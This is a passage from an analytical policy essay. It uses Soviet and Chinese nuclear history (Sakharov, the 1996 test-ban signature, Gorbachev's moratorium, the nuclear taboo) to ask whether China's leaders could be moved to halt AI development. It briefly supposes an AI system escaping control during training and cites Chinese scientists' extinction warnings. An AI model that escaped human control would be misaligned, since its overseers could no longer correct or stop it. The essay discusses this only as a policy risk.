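In July 1961 Khrushchev told a meeting of officials and scientists at the Kremlin that nuclear tests would resume. Only Sakharov openly objected, arguing that new tests would add little technical knowledge and would harm international security. According to the biographical site sakharov.space, Khrushchev angrily told him not to instruct politicians and said he would be a "jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov.

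Sakharov was too late in any case. The meeting took place on July 10, but the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of a Conversation between N. S. Khrushchev and Chen Yi* (1961) shows that Khrushchev had mentioned his plan to a Chinese deputy premier on July 5. The conflict with the West over Berlin was growing more dangerous at the time. In September, when the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, raised the tests' effect on world opinion, Khrushchev defended them as a necessary response to Western threats, according to the same archive's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961).

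Sakharov obeyed and helped prepare the new tests. On October 30 the Soviet Union exploded his team's bomb, the most powerful in history, with a yield usually given as 50 to 58 megatons. He estimated that this one explosion would eventually harm more than half a million people. In 1962 he tried desperately to prevent another test that he considered technically pointless. When he failed, he put his face on the table and wept.

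The following year, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in Moscow banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The American Institute of Physics credits Sakharov with persuading the Soviet leadership to accept this limited ban, which the Americans had proposed. Sakharov said only that he had contributed to it and was proud of having done so.

Sakharov kept his influence as long as he confined his objections to official channels. In 1968 he let his essay on peace and intellectual freedom circulate without permission. In memoirs excerpted in TIME's *Sakharov*, he recalls that Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, sent Yuli Khariton, Sakharov's scientific superior, to ask him to withdraw it. Sakharov refused. That July, foreign radio stations broadcast news of the essay, and the authorities barred him from secret work after 18 years at the weapons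 laboratory. He lost his access to the people who decided Soviet nuclear policy, although he could still speak to the world.

### What the scientists changed

Soviet leaders would probably have learned about the danger of nuclear war without Kurchatov. American officials described the effects of hydrogen bombs at press conferences in March 1954, and Zhukov supervised an exercise with a real atomic bomb that September. But the physicists added authority, because a party leader could dismiss an American warning as blackmail more easily than a warning from the men who had built his own bombs. Smirnov and Zubok say the weapons designers, above all Kurchatov, played a critical role in helping the leadership understand the danger. Smirnov worked at the institute named after Kurchatov, so this may overstate their role, but the change in doctrine between 1954 and 1956 is consistent with it.

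However, the same two scholars concede that understanding the danger did not end the arms race and even made the confrontation worse. In 1956 Moscow reminded Britain and France that Soviet missiles could reach them, and Khrushchev took much larger risks over Berlin and Cuba. Soviet leaders concluded that they must avoid nuclear war but kept building the weapons. They could do both because nuclear weapons are dangerous mainly when used. If an AI system could escape control during training, a government could not protect itself just by deciding not to use it. China's leaders could still respond as Soviet leaders did, accepting that AI might end civilization and continuing to develop it.

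The scientists had less influence over testing than over doctrine. Khrushchev stopped tests in 1958, when he had little to lose by stopping, and resumed them in 1961, when he wanted to show strength. The 1963 treaty followed the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both sides. The treaty still allowed underground tests, so the two governments avoided their long dispute over inspections and the Soviet Union could conduct hundreds more tests. Sakharov pressed for this compromise, which removed most of the fallout and left the weapons program intact. It saved many lives, if his estimates were right, and this is where a moral argument may have made a difference. Most of the people saved were foreigners or not yet born, and their deaths could not have threatened Khrushchev's rule.

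### Few ways in, but quick results

A later Soviet case suggests that authoritarian leaders can change course quickly if the right person persuades them. Thomas Risse-Kappen's *Ideas Do Not Float Freely* (1994) traces the idea of "common security", which holds that in the nuclear age a country is safe only if its opponent also feels safe. Egon Bahr, a West German Social Democrat, introduced it to an international commission led by the former Swedish prime minister Olof Palme. Georgii Arbatov, a member of the commission, headed a Moscow institute that studied the United States and Canada. The commission published its report in 1982, but for several years such exchanges had almost no effect on Soviet policy.

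Then Gorbachev came to power, and Arbatov became one of his advisers. In February 1986 Gorbachev told a party congress that security between the two superpowers could only be mutual. In December 1988 he announced large unilateral troop cuts, siding with civilian experts against officers who wanted the new doctrine to change as little as possible. He gave the 1986 speech less than four years after the commission's report. West Germany took about ten years to reach a political consensus on the same idea, and the United States never adopted it.

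Risse-Kappen argues that foreign experts and their ideas need a way into a political system and allies inside it who can get a policy adopted. Western arms control advocates easily found sympathetic members of Congress, but they could not keep a majority together in a system with so many competing centers of power. In Moscow they could reach hardly anyone who mattered until a receptive general secretary took office, and after that they did not need public support. Evangelista (1995), in *The Paradox of State Strength*, found that disarmament advocates influenced Soviet policy on nuclear testing and strategic defenses in the 1980s. When the Soviet system opened up after 1989, they could campaign more freely but had less success getting their policies carried out.

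Economic decline is a competing explanation. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complained that scholars had produced dozens of elaborate accounts of how ideas ended the Cold War and only a few bare sketches of the material pressures on Moscow. A government that is struggling to pay for an arms race has good reason to welcome arguments for fewer weapons. Risse-Kappen's best reply is that decline did not determine which new policy Gorbachev would choose, and that Gorbachev had few firm convictions about foreign affairs when he took office. Both accounts can be partly right, since advisers may have shaped the details and speed of a retreat that was already in the leadership's interest.

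The argument fits China fairly well, given Xi's dominance. But it implies that a persuaded leader can change his mind just as quickly, as Khrushchev did about nuclear testing. It also doesn't explain how outsiders could make a leader receptive. Western advocates of arms control got their chance in Moscow because Leonid Brezhnev and his two elderly successors died. Advocates of an AI halt may not want to wait for Xi's successor, who might be no more open to them.

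### China's scientific advisers

Politburo study sessions are the most visible route from Chinese experts to the top leadership. An expert lectures on a subject that party officials have chosen, the members discuss it, and Xi uses a speech to tell the bureaucracy what to conclude. The Politburo has held only two sessions on AI, with lectures by Gao Wen of Peking University in 2018 and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University in April 2025. Neither is among the Chinese scientists best known for warning about human extinction. State media publish Xi's remarks but not the lecture, so outsiders can't tell whether Zheng raised the dangers that Xi mentioned in 2025 or party staff had already written them into Xi's speech.

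Other scientists have less formal access. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, describe several who combine official standing at home with contacts abroad:

| Adviser | Position | Warnings and work on AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing; China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing | Told a 2024 conference in Shanghai that people would "be eliminated" if they did nothing about AI |
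| Xue Lan | Policy scholar at Tsinghua; outside adviser to the State Council | Chaired the body behind the 2021 ethics code; co-wrote an article in *Science* on irreversible loss of human control |
| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences; member of a national committee on AI governance | Warned the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction |
| Fu Ying | Former vice minister of foreign affairs; heads a security institute at Tsinghua | Has led long-running talks on AI with American think tanks |

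None of them appears to have suffered for these warnings, and Xi sent Yao a public letter of praise in 2024. They have been treated better than Peng or Sakharov, but they have also asked for less. They can warn of extinction without accusing the party of anything, and the subject gives Chinese diplomats something to discuss with foreigners. An adviser who said in public that Xi's technology policy endangered the country would test the party's tolerance much more.

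These scientists and officials, along with several state-backed laboratories, set up the China AI Safety and Development Association. Concern about catastrophic risk had been spreading among Chinese researchers since the late 2010s. In November 2023 China took part in an international summit at Bletchley Park in England, where Britain and the United States announced government institutes to test advanced models. Several Chinese groups then competed to become China's equivalent. The 2024 plenum's call for AI safety regulation encouraged them, and the association launched in February 2025 at a summit in Paris. It included all the leading groups, so the government did not have to choose among them.

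In June 2025 Singer and colleagues could find no sign that the association had its own staff, research teams or budget. Its British counterpart had more than 100 staff and £50 million a year. The association's website was only in English, and its address was at Tsinghua. Some of its members test models, but the association itself mainly represents China abroad. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order. Fu Ying said it had government support but didn't specify which ministry provided it. Singer and colleagues think the party backs the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions, though they believe the association's leading scientists are sincerely worried.

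The association might still influence policy at home. Singer and colleagues see the 2025 study session as a sign that the leadership was listening to the association's experts, and Xi's 2026 warning about loss of control is consistent with that. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have signed voluntary safety commitments modeled partly on international ones. But Xi was asking for controllable AI years before the association existed.

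The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants an international halt, gives a more hopeful reading in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The memo collects statements by Chinese scientists and officials. In one, Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Standing Committee, criticized "reckless competition among countries" at Davos in January 2025. A warning from someone of his rank shows that concern has spread beyond universities. But Ding, like most of the others quoted, was speaking to foreigners, and he asked for rules under the United Nations. None of the officials in the memo proposes a halt.

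### Doubts about the AI drive

Some Chinese economists and engineers also warn that AI may not deliver what the leadership expects. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) collects their objections. Pan Helin, an economist on an expert committee of the industry ministry, warns that local tax breaks and investment could produce far more capacity than the country needs, as happened with solar panels and electric vehicles. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences fears that provinces rushing to build the same projects will be left with bad debts. The party secretary of Guangxi, a poor southern region with a small role in AI, had declared that the region could not be absent from the industry.

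Other critics doubt the technology or its economic value. Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, says that enthusiasts generalize from isolated successes. Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration, said in 2025 that large models were still far from being real tools of production. The economist Wu Xiaoying sees plenty of investment in AI but no matching rise in productivity across the economy. Cai Fang, who studies labor at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, warns that the gains from automation do not lead to more jobs. Some of the technical doubts look weaker now that models have improved, but better models do not affect the worries about debt and duplication, which depend on how provinces spend money.

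Xi seems to have heard the complaint about duplication. At a conference on urban policy in July 2025, he said officials always proposed the same few projects, such as AI, computing power and new energy vehicles, and asked whether every province should be developing these industries. His question resembles Tan's criticism, but Xi could have reached the same view by looking at provincial debts. He was asking for better coordination, and the State Council announced its ambitious AI Plus targets the next month. Fu also notes that developers have kept releasing new language models with limited commercial use.

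The critics risk little because they mostly blame overeager provinces and companies, and their advice would save the central government money. They are unlikely allies of scientists who fear extinction, since people who think language models are overrated have little reason to expect one to escape control. Still, the two kinds of advice could reinforce each other. The insecure autocrat in the earlier illustration expected AI to raise his chance of keeping office from 80% to 90%, and he tolerated a 9.9% risk of catastrophe. If economists convinced him that AI would raise it only to 83%, he would tolerate just 3.2%. Scientists who put the risk at 5% would then persuade him to halt, which they could not have done before.

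### Interest or conscience

Most of these warnings concerned threats to the leaders' own interests. Kurchatov's memorandum described a war in which the Soviet leadership would die with everyone else, and Yao's prediction that people will be eliminated includes the Politburo. The economists write about debts and unemployment, which the party already fears. A scientist with a moral motive may still argue from survival because that is more likely to work. Such advice can matter a great deal, because a ruler who underestimates a danger will not act against it, even to protect himself.

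Sakharov's work on fallout is the clearest exception. He asked Khrushchev to care about people who would die long after both of them, but that argument seems to have carried little weight by itself. Khrushchev allowed the work to be published when it embarrassed the Americans, ignored Sakharov's argument in 1961 when it conflicted with his strategy, and eventually accepted a treaty that served the same end and required little military sacrifice. Among the Chinese advisers, Zeng Yi has come nearest to making a comparable request. In 2023 he signed an open letter asking every laboratory in the world to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He kept his official positions, and the Chinese government did not order a pause.

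## Moral conviction, ideology and international standing as reasons for restraint

Arms control is the best place to look for authoritarian leaders who acted against their own interests, because a government that limits its own weapons gives up something it could have kept. The strongest candidates are China's signing of a nuclear test ban in 1996 and Mikhail Gorbachev's decision in 1985 to stop Soviet tests while the Americans went on testing. Either would be evidence of motives other than self-interest if the leaders expected to lose power or security and got nothing in return.

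### China and the test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. Governments negotiated it in Geneva from January 1994 to August 1996, and China signed it on September 24, the day it opened for signature. China seemed to have more to lose than the other nuclear powers. It had exploded 45 devices since 1964, while the United States had exploded more than 1,000 and could feed the data into computer models. Notes of an arms-control meeting from the early 1990s, published by the Federation of American Scientists, record the objection that a ban would only freeze the American and Russian lead.

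Chinese officials disagreed over the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. According to *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (Gill and Medeiros, 2000), officers and weapons scientists argued that China was not technically ready to stop testing. They worried that American missile defenses might one day prevent China's small nuclear force from retaliating. The Foreign Ministry replied that China's image as a responsible great power was at stake, and the leadership sided with the ministry. China had never before accepted a verifiable limit on its own weapons in a multilateral treaty.

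Johnston (2007), in *Social States*, uses China's decision to accept the nuclear test ban to examine whether concern for standing can change what a great power does. In his account, diplomats who join international bodies may copy the other members' routines, come to share their beliefs, or comply because they want approval and fear disapproval. He attributes China's decision to the desire for approval. In his view, China accepted a real military disadvantage without being paid to do so.

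The disapproval was strong. France finished its last tests in January 1996, which left China the only country still testing. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which lie near China's test site, formally protested. Most developing countries, for which China had long claimed to speak, also wanted the test ban treaty. When the United Nations approved the text in September, 158 countries voted for it and only India, Bhutan and Libya voted against, according to *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

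Skeptics reply that China signed only after it had finished the tests it needed. It carried out six in the 25 months to July 1996, about twice its usual rate. Meanwhile, Chinese negotiators slowed the talks by insisting on an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions. They dropped their main objections shortly after Beijing announced that it would test just once more. According to the Wisconsin Project's *China's Nuclear Update* (1999), the tests were meant to produce smaller, more powerful warheads, which would let missiles fly farther and perhaps carry several warheads each. The program seems to have gone well, since Zhang (2025), in *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing*, concludes that China can make smaller and lighter warheads than some experts had suggested.

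China has since expanded its arsenal without any confirmed new test. *The Bomb is Back* (Zhao, 2026) cites American government estimates of about 200 warheads in 2019 and 600 in 2025. The ban therefore set China back less than its officers had feared, but the leaders of 1996 could not be sure of that. They had refused their own weapons scientists' requests for more tests, which suggests that they expected some loss. How much they expected is unclear. In 1999 the government claimed that China had mastered the design of miniaturized warheads by the 1980s, but it was then denying that it had stolen American designs, so it had reason to exaggerate its own achievements.

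The claim that China received no side payment is also open to question. Japan froze its grants to China in 1995 in protest at the tests. After China signed, Japan opened negotiations on about $5.3 billion in new loans, and in 1997 it announced that it would restore the grants. But China had tested twice more during the freeze, so the money can't have mattered much. *Chinese nuclear threat is real*, a 1999 opinion article in The Japan Times, repeats a newspaper report that the American defense secretary offered China technology for simulating tests in exchange for its signature. The account is second-hand and does not show that China accepted.

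A more basic objection is that standing is useful. In a review of Johnston's book, Ambrosetti (2010) rejects its sharp division between reputation and material power, because political elites whom others respect can obtain more resources. He adds that powerful states help create the international disapproval that others fear. The Foreign Ministry's own arguments support him. It told China's leaders that signing would give them more room for maneuver abroad, a peaceful setting for economic growth, and a better chance of further cuts in American and Russian weapons. A leadership that cared only about its ruling interests could have accepted all these arguments.

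China also obtained a weak treaty. It insisted that every country able to test, including India, Israel and Pakistan, join before the treaty took full legal force, as CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations* recounts. India refused, and the treaty is still not in force. *Deflective Cooperation*, a study of Cold War talks on conventional weapons, argues more generally that when governments face social pressure to create an institution but continue to disagree about its merits, they create one that saves face. A government that joined an AI agreement for the sake of its standing would have the same reason to seek the weakest version that still earned approval.

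It is also uncertain whether China has kept to the ban. In February 2026 the United States accused it of a secret test in June 2020. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports that Beijing called the charge groundless. The treaty's monitors had recorded two small seismic events 12 seconds apart on the day of the alleged test, but both were far too weak for the network to identify a cause. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty.

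This case is only partial evidence that an authoritarian government can be moved by something other than its own interests. China's leaders overruled their military for the sake of the country's standing, and no known payment explains why. But there is no evidence that they valued standing for its own sake, and little sign of moral conviction. Gill and Medeiros note that the public record presents the decision as taken in China's national interest.

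### Gorbachev's moratorium

In July 1985, less than five months after taking office, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear tests on August 6, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt was to last until the end of the year, or longer if the United States joined. The Reagan administration refused. It wanted to keep testing, doubted that anyone could detect small Soviet tests, and pointed out that Soviet scientists had been testing heavily just before the announcement.

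Gorbachev extended the moratorium repeatedly anyway. The Soviet Union carried out 27 tests in 1984 and none in 1986, when the United States carried out 14. He ended the moratorium only in February 1987, after the first American test of that year. Soviet weapons designers had gone more than 18 months without new test data, and the military had objected. But an arsenal of tens of thousands of warheads could still deter any attack, and the designers made up some of the delay with 23 tests in 1987.

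Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, advised Gorbachev and helped him keep the moratorium going. In May 1986 the academy signed an agreement with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to monitor test sites in both countries. By July American seismologists were running instruments in Kazakhstan, near the main Soviet test site, which had been closed to foreigners for decades. Their presence weakened the American argument that Moscow would never allow verification. Velikhov had to overcome resistance from officials who regarded the visitors as spies. He could do this because he had access to Gorbachev, much as Igor Kurchatov had used his access to Khrushchev in the 1950s.

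The rival explanation for Gorbachev's decision to halt nuclear tests is economic strain. The Soviet Union was spending a far larger share of its income on defense than the United States and badly needed a slower arms race. A mutual test ban would also have hampered Reagan's missile defense program, which included work on a laser powered by a nuclear explosion. But strain explains why Gorbachev wanted the Americans to stop better than it explains why he stopped first, since tests were such a small part of the military budget that suspending them saved little.

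Gorbachev may simply have expected his moratorium on nuclear tests to influence American politics. On August 8, 1986, the US House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest American tests for a year, and ten days later he extended the moratorium again. Congress dropped the measure that October, just before he met Reagan in Reykjavik. This timing fits a political calculation, but there is also evidence that he acted from conviction. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000, and in May, when he extended the moratorium in a televised speech about Chernobyl, he presented the disaster as a warning of what nuclear war would do.

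Gorbachev's moratorium comes closer to passing the test than China's signature does. He accepted a known military disadvantage without compensation, and he persisted for more than a year after the Americans refused to join. But the disadvantage was modest, and he ended the moratorium when the Americans still did not join. Chinese leaders are also unlikely to take him as a model, since the Communist Party teaches its members that he destroyed the Soviet Union.

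### Fear and bravado at the top

A leader might also hold back because the thought of mass death appalls him. The best-known account of such a reaction comes from Adrian Danilevich, a Soviet general who worked on strategy at the General Staff. In the early 1990s he described a 1972 exercise to John Hines, an American researcher interviewing former Soviet officials for the Pentagon. Officers told Leonid Brezhnev and his prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, that an American first strike would probably kill 80 million Soviet citizens, destroy 85% of industry, and reduce the armed forces to a thousandth of their strength.

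Brezhnev then had to press a button that would launch three missiles with dummy warheads. According to Danilevich, he turned pale, trembled, and asked his defense minister several times to confirm that nothing real would happen. The story depends on one man's memory of an event two decades earlier, and its most vivid details are the hardest to check. Still, Danilevich had little obvious reason to invent a scene that made his former commander look weak.

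Even if the story is true, Brezhnev's distress did not stop the arms race. He signed the first agreements limiting strategic missiles and missile defenses in May 1972, but the exercise can't have prompted the negotiations, which began in 1969. He denied in 1977 that he was seeking military superiority, and in 1982 he promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Like Khrushchev before him, he wanted to avoid nuclear war but kept building the weapons. The Soviet stockpile grew from about 12,000 warheads in 1970 to about 30,000 in 1980, and Moscow secretly expanded its biological weapons program after signing a treaty against such weapons.

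At a meeting of communist parties in Moscow in November 1957, Mao Zedong said that if half of humanity died in a nuclear war, the other half would survive, imperialism would be gone and the whole world would become socialist. Zhao argues that Mao's willingness to contemplate such a war alarmed Khrushchev, who in 1959 ended the Soviet help Mao wanted for China's nuclear program.

These remarks may not show what Mao would have done. China had no bomb in 1957, and a leader without one had reason to insist that the American bomb did not frighten him. Zhao points out that Stalin had played down atomic weapons for the same reason. In 1957 Mao also said that China should strive for 15 years of peace to grow strong. When he feared a Soviet nuclear attack in 1969, he ordered the army to prepare for nuclear war, but he also agreed to talks with Moscow and left Beijing for a safer city. He acted more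 cautiously than he spoke, though his caution is little evidence of whether the deaths of others troubled him.

Mao's successors took other views. Under Deng Xiaoping, China developed a neutron bomb, which kills mainly by radiation, and in the late 1980s decided not to deploy it. His government also ended work on two types of battlefield warhead. Zhao explains that Deng and like-minded officials thought such weapons too easy to use for a country that needed only to deter attack. Deng also wanted to spend less on the military and more on the economy, so the decision served his interests and is not evidence of moral scruple. Xi Jinping has since abandoned much of this restraint. Zhao attributes the current buildup largely to Xi's belief that a stronger arsenal will stabilize relations with Washington, which hardly anyone in China is allowed to question in public.

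### The nuclear taboo

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation can't fully explain this, because nuclear powers have fought enemies without nuclear weapons, and sometimes lost. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that American leaders held back in Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War partly because using the bomb had come to seem wrong. She traces this belief to protest movements, non-nuclear governments and debates at the United Nations.

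In her account, democratic publics at first restrained leaders who did not share the belief. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo was an obstacle they ought to get rid of. They never did, partly because they feared the reaction of allies and the public. Over time officials came to believe in the prohibition themselves, and by 1991 they gave little serious thought to using nuclear weapons.

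Other scholars doubt that the restraint is moral. T. V. Paul describes a tradition that leaders observe largely to protect their reputations and avoid setting a precedent. The public may also be less opposed to nuclear use than Tannenwald's account implies. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported in 2017 that about 59% of Americans surveyed would approve of a nuclear strike that killed 100,000 Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers.

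It is harder to say whether authoritarian leaders share the taboo. The Soviet Union left Afghanistan in 1989 without using nuclear weapons, and China did not use them in its costly war against Vietnam in 1979. Both could have had purely practical reasons, such as a lack of suitable targets or fear of how other powers would respond, and too little of the archives is open to tell. Zhao notes that in 1969 Mao showed no confidence that a taboo would protect China. He also reports that authoritative Chinese military documents discuss the option of threatening nuclear use to deter non-nuclear strikes on strategic targets.

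Vladimir Putin has repeatedly hinted at using nuclear weapons during the war in Ukraine. A leader who found their use unthinkable would be less likely to make such hints. In November 2022 Xi publicly opposed both the use of nuclear weapons and threats to use them. His statement shows that China considers the norm against nuclear use worth invoking against others, including a partner, and that Putin would lose support he needs if he broke it.

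Even a firm taboo on use would be a poor model for halting AI development, since states designed, produced and tested nuclear weapons for decades despite the taboo on using them. A similar norm for AI might keep certain systems out of weapons or police work while companies trained stronger ones. It would become a reason to halt development only if people came to see training itself as forbidden.

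### Ideology in both directions

Marxism gives Chinese leaders a reason to value technical progress beyond the wealth and power it brings. Karl Marx held that history moves forward as productive forces (labor, tools and knowledge) grow, and that a social order falls when it starts to hold them back. Deng drew on this theory in 1988 when he called science and technology the primary productive force. Xi has promoted "new quality productive forces" since 2023, with AI among the most important. In these terms, a party that stopped AI would be holding back the productive forces, as Marx expected a ruling class to do before it fell.

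The same tradition also contains a warning that resembles present fears about AI. In 1844 Marx wrote that what workers make under capitalism confronts them as an alien power, independent of them. But Marx blamed private ownership for this, so a Chinese Marxist can conclude that AI is dangerous in the hands of American companies and safe under the party. Ideology would then support more state control of AI, which the party wants in any case.

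"People-centered" development, Xi's phrase for putting the population's welfare first, is similarly flexible. Beijing's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative used it to call for AI that serves human well-being. Official Chinese doctrine on human rights ranks subsistence and development above political freedoms, so the duty to the people is mainly to make them better off. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build and use AI. A leader who sincerely believed in this duty might see a halt as unfair to people who had yet to benefit. Evidence that AI would kill them could persuade him to accept one, but the doctrine has no rule for weighing that danger against continued poverty.

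Some Chinese philosophers make a more direct case for limits. Zhao Tingyang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has called unlimited technological progress a gamble and opposed building machines that can reflect on their own purposes and change them. But Bing Song, who edited a collection of Chinese philosophers' essays on AI, reports that many of them feel less threatened than Western thinkers do because Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist traditions do not set humans above the rest of nature. A leader can therefore find arguments in Chinese ethics both for and against restraint, and choose whichever suits him.

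In March 2022, just over three years after a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies, China's central party and government offices issued guidelines that put ethics ahead of research. The guidelines require ethical review and list risk control as a principle, but they are also meant to promote scientific progress. Like China's ethics code for AI, they were written on the assumption that research would continue under supervision.

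China's position on autonomous weapons shows that a government can make a moral commitment while giving up very little. At UN talks in Geneva in April 2018, Chinese diplomats supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons but not on their development. Their definition covered only weapons that killed indiscriminately and that nobody could stop once activated. Few armies would want such a weapon, because it could kill their own soldiers. China could therefore endorse human control without ruling out any research its military valued.

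### Holding leaders to their words

Even insincere promises might restrain a government to some degree. *Coercive Engagement*, a book chapter on American policy toward China, explains China's 1996 decision to sign the nuclear test ban without assuming that its leaders had changed their beliefs. It argues that the United States and its allies held them to their own public commitments. China had called for the complete abolition of nuclear weapons since its first test in 1964, and in 1993 it had promised to help conclude a test ban by 1996. Refusing to sign would have shown that three decades of speeches were empty.

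The chapter links this pressure to China's talk of a "peaceful rise", but Chinese officials adopted that slogan only in 2003, so the older promises must have mattered more in 1996. The argument also needs a reason why other statements did not constrain China. In 1992 China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits it to work towards disarmament, yet it stayed out of the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. In 2015 Xi said beside President Obama that China did not intend to militarize its artificial islands in the South China Sea, but by 2018, according to American officials, China had placed missiles on three of them.

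China seems more likely to accept an arms treaty when other major powers do. It also refused to sign the 1997 ban on landmines, as Ambrosetti notes in discussing Johnston's counterexamples. He thinks that pressure was weaker because activists had driven the negotiations outside the usual channels between governments. The United States, Russia and India also stayed out of that ban, and all the other nuclear powers stayed out of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Before the test ban, by contrast, the other declared nuclear powers had stopped testing and had promised to support the treaty. China would be in a similar position over AI only if the United States had already agreed to halt.

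Precise commitments are also harder to evade. Everyone could see whether China signed the test ban by the end of 1996, but Xi's statement that AI should always remain under human control sets no date and forbids no particular system. Foreign diplomats can quote it when asking for tests, emergency procedures and information about accidents. If they quoted it to demand a halt, Chinese officials could answer that their supervision already kept AI under control.

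Citizens can try to hold a government to its promises as well, though at great risk. In 1975 the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act because it wanted the West to accept Europe's postwar borders. The act also included promises on human rights, and the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents formed a group in Moscow to report violations. The police arrested Orlov in 1977, and by 1982 repression had forced the group to disband. The political scientist Daniel Thomas argues that the Helsinki promises still helped bring about the reforms of the late 1980s. If he is right, the promises constrained Soviet leaders, but only after more than ten years and under a general secretary who wanted reform.

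Officials inside the government may be able to use a leader's words most effectively. In the 1990s Chinese diplomats could tell their superiors that China's credibility was at stake, and their own careers were tied to arms control. But diplomats can play this role only if they know what their government is doing. In 2019, as Zhao recounts, the head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department assured a conference that launching missiles on warning of an attack would contradict China's policy of never using nuclear weapons first. He apparently did not know that the military was already working towards that capability. A diplomat who promised restraint in AI could likewise be sincere but unaware of what the government was doing.

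### Moral reasons with and without interests

In these cases, moral reasons and standing had the most effect where leaders gave up little by holding back. To see why, suppose the leader in the earlier illustration, who values holding office at 1, also values the world's approval for a halt, for its own sake, at 0.02. The secure autocrat gives up only 0.018 by halting if no catastrophe would have occurred, so approval alone would persuade him, even if he saw no danger in AI. The insecure autocrat gives up 0.09, so approval worth 0.02 would not be enough.

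The prospect of approval could still decide the matter for him if he was also afraid. It would lower the highest risk he would tolerate from 9.9% to 7.7%, so if he put the danger at 8%, he would halt only if he expected approval. An observer would then find it very hard to say whether fear or standing had moved him, since neither would have done so alone.

China resembled the secure autocrat when it stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1996. A burst of tests had left it with less to lose by stopping, and world opinion was then enough to persuade it. China would give up much more by halting AI development, because AI, unlike nuclear testing, contributes to economic growth and policing. Its leaders would have to value approval far more than they did in 1996, or believe that AI endangered them as well.

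Gorbachev came closest to acting on conviction without waiting for his rival, and his moratorium on nuclear testing also shows how long such restraint can last when the rival does not respond. The Soviet Union and the United States both eventually stopped testing. The last Soviet test was in October 1990, when the Cold War was ending. Congress imposed a moratorium in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and both sides had much less to fear from stopping.

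## Public opinion without elections, and the comparison with democracies

In 1992 Congress attached a moratorium on nuclear tests to a spending bill that President George H. W. Bush wanted, and he signed the bill even though he opposed the moratorium. No Chinese institution could do that to Xi Jinping. Chinese officials do respond to some kinds of public pressure, however, so a case for halting AI development that works on voters might also have some effect in Beijing. In the United States, meanwhile, voters in 2026 were having trouble getting the limits on AI that they said they wanted.

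### When Chinese officials answer citizens

Most Chinese counties run online forums where people can send questions and complaints to the local government. In an experiment reported in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) used these forums to send 2,103 counties a request in the name of an unemployed man with a sick mother and a son at school. His neighborhood committee had told him he did not qualify for *dibao*, a cash benefit for the poorest households, and he asked the county to help him get it. Some counties received only this request, and the others received it with one of three randomly assigned additions.

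| Addition to the request | Counties | Share that replied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 519 | 32% |
| Others nearby have the same problem, and they will work out what they can do together | 525 | 42% |
| He will have to report the matter to higher officials | 531 | 40% |
| He is a long-standing party member who has always followed the party's leadership | 528 | 36% |

The hint of collective action and the threat to appeal to the county's superiors each raised the reply rate by about a quarter to a third. The claim of party loyalty had no statistically significant effect. Selectorate theory would predict this, since an ordinary party member belongs to the selectorate but no leader needs his support. The hint of collective action also raised the share of counties that posted a public reply online from 21% to over 31%, perhaps because officials wanted the man's neighbors to see that the county was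 dealing with the problem.

A polite reply took the counties very little effort, and Chen and colleagues did not measure whether anyone would have received money. The man was also asking for a benefit that already existed, which is much easier to grant than a change in national policy. Still, in a separate study, Greg Distelhorst and Yue Hou sent more than 1,200 requests to Chinese local governments and concluded in 2017 that these governments were about as responsive as similar offices in democracies.

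China's censors also treat criticism differently from collective action. In 2011 Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts downloaded millions of posts from almost 1,400 Chinese websites soon after they appeared, then checked which ones had vanished. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), they reported that censors had removed about 13%. Harsh criticism of officials and policies usually stayed up. The censors concentrated on posts about events that had brought people together or might do so, and deleted those that supported the government as readily as those that attacked it. They even deleted posts about a run on iodized salt after the Fukushima nuclear accident, which began with a rumor that the salt protected against radiation. The researchers later submitted their own posts to 100 websites, varying the content at random,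 and got much the same result.

King, Pan and Roberts reason that leaders can learn from criticism which officials and policies are causing anger, while a crowd can threaten the government whatever its message. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky objected in 2019 that the government had invited much of the tolerated criticism by asking for public comments on draft policies. Censors have also become stricter since 2011, especially about Xi. Even so, a Chinese office worker can probably complain online that a chatbot took his job, but censors would probably delete a post asking others to meet him outside the company's data center.

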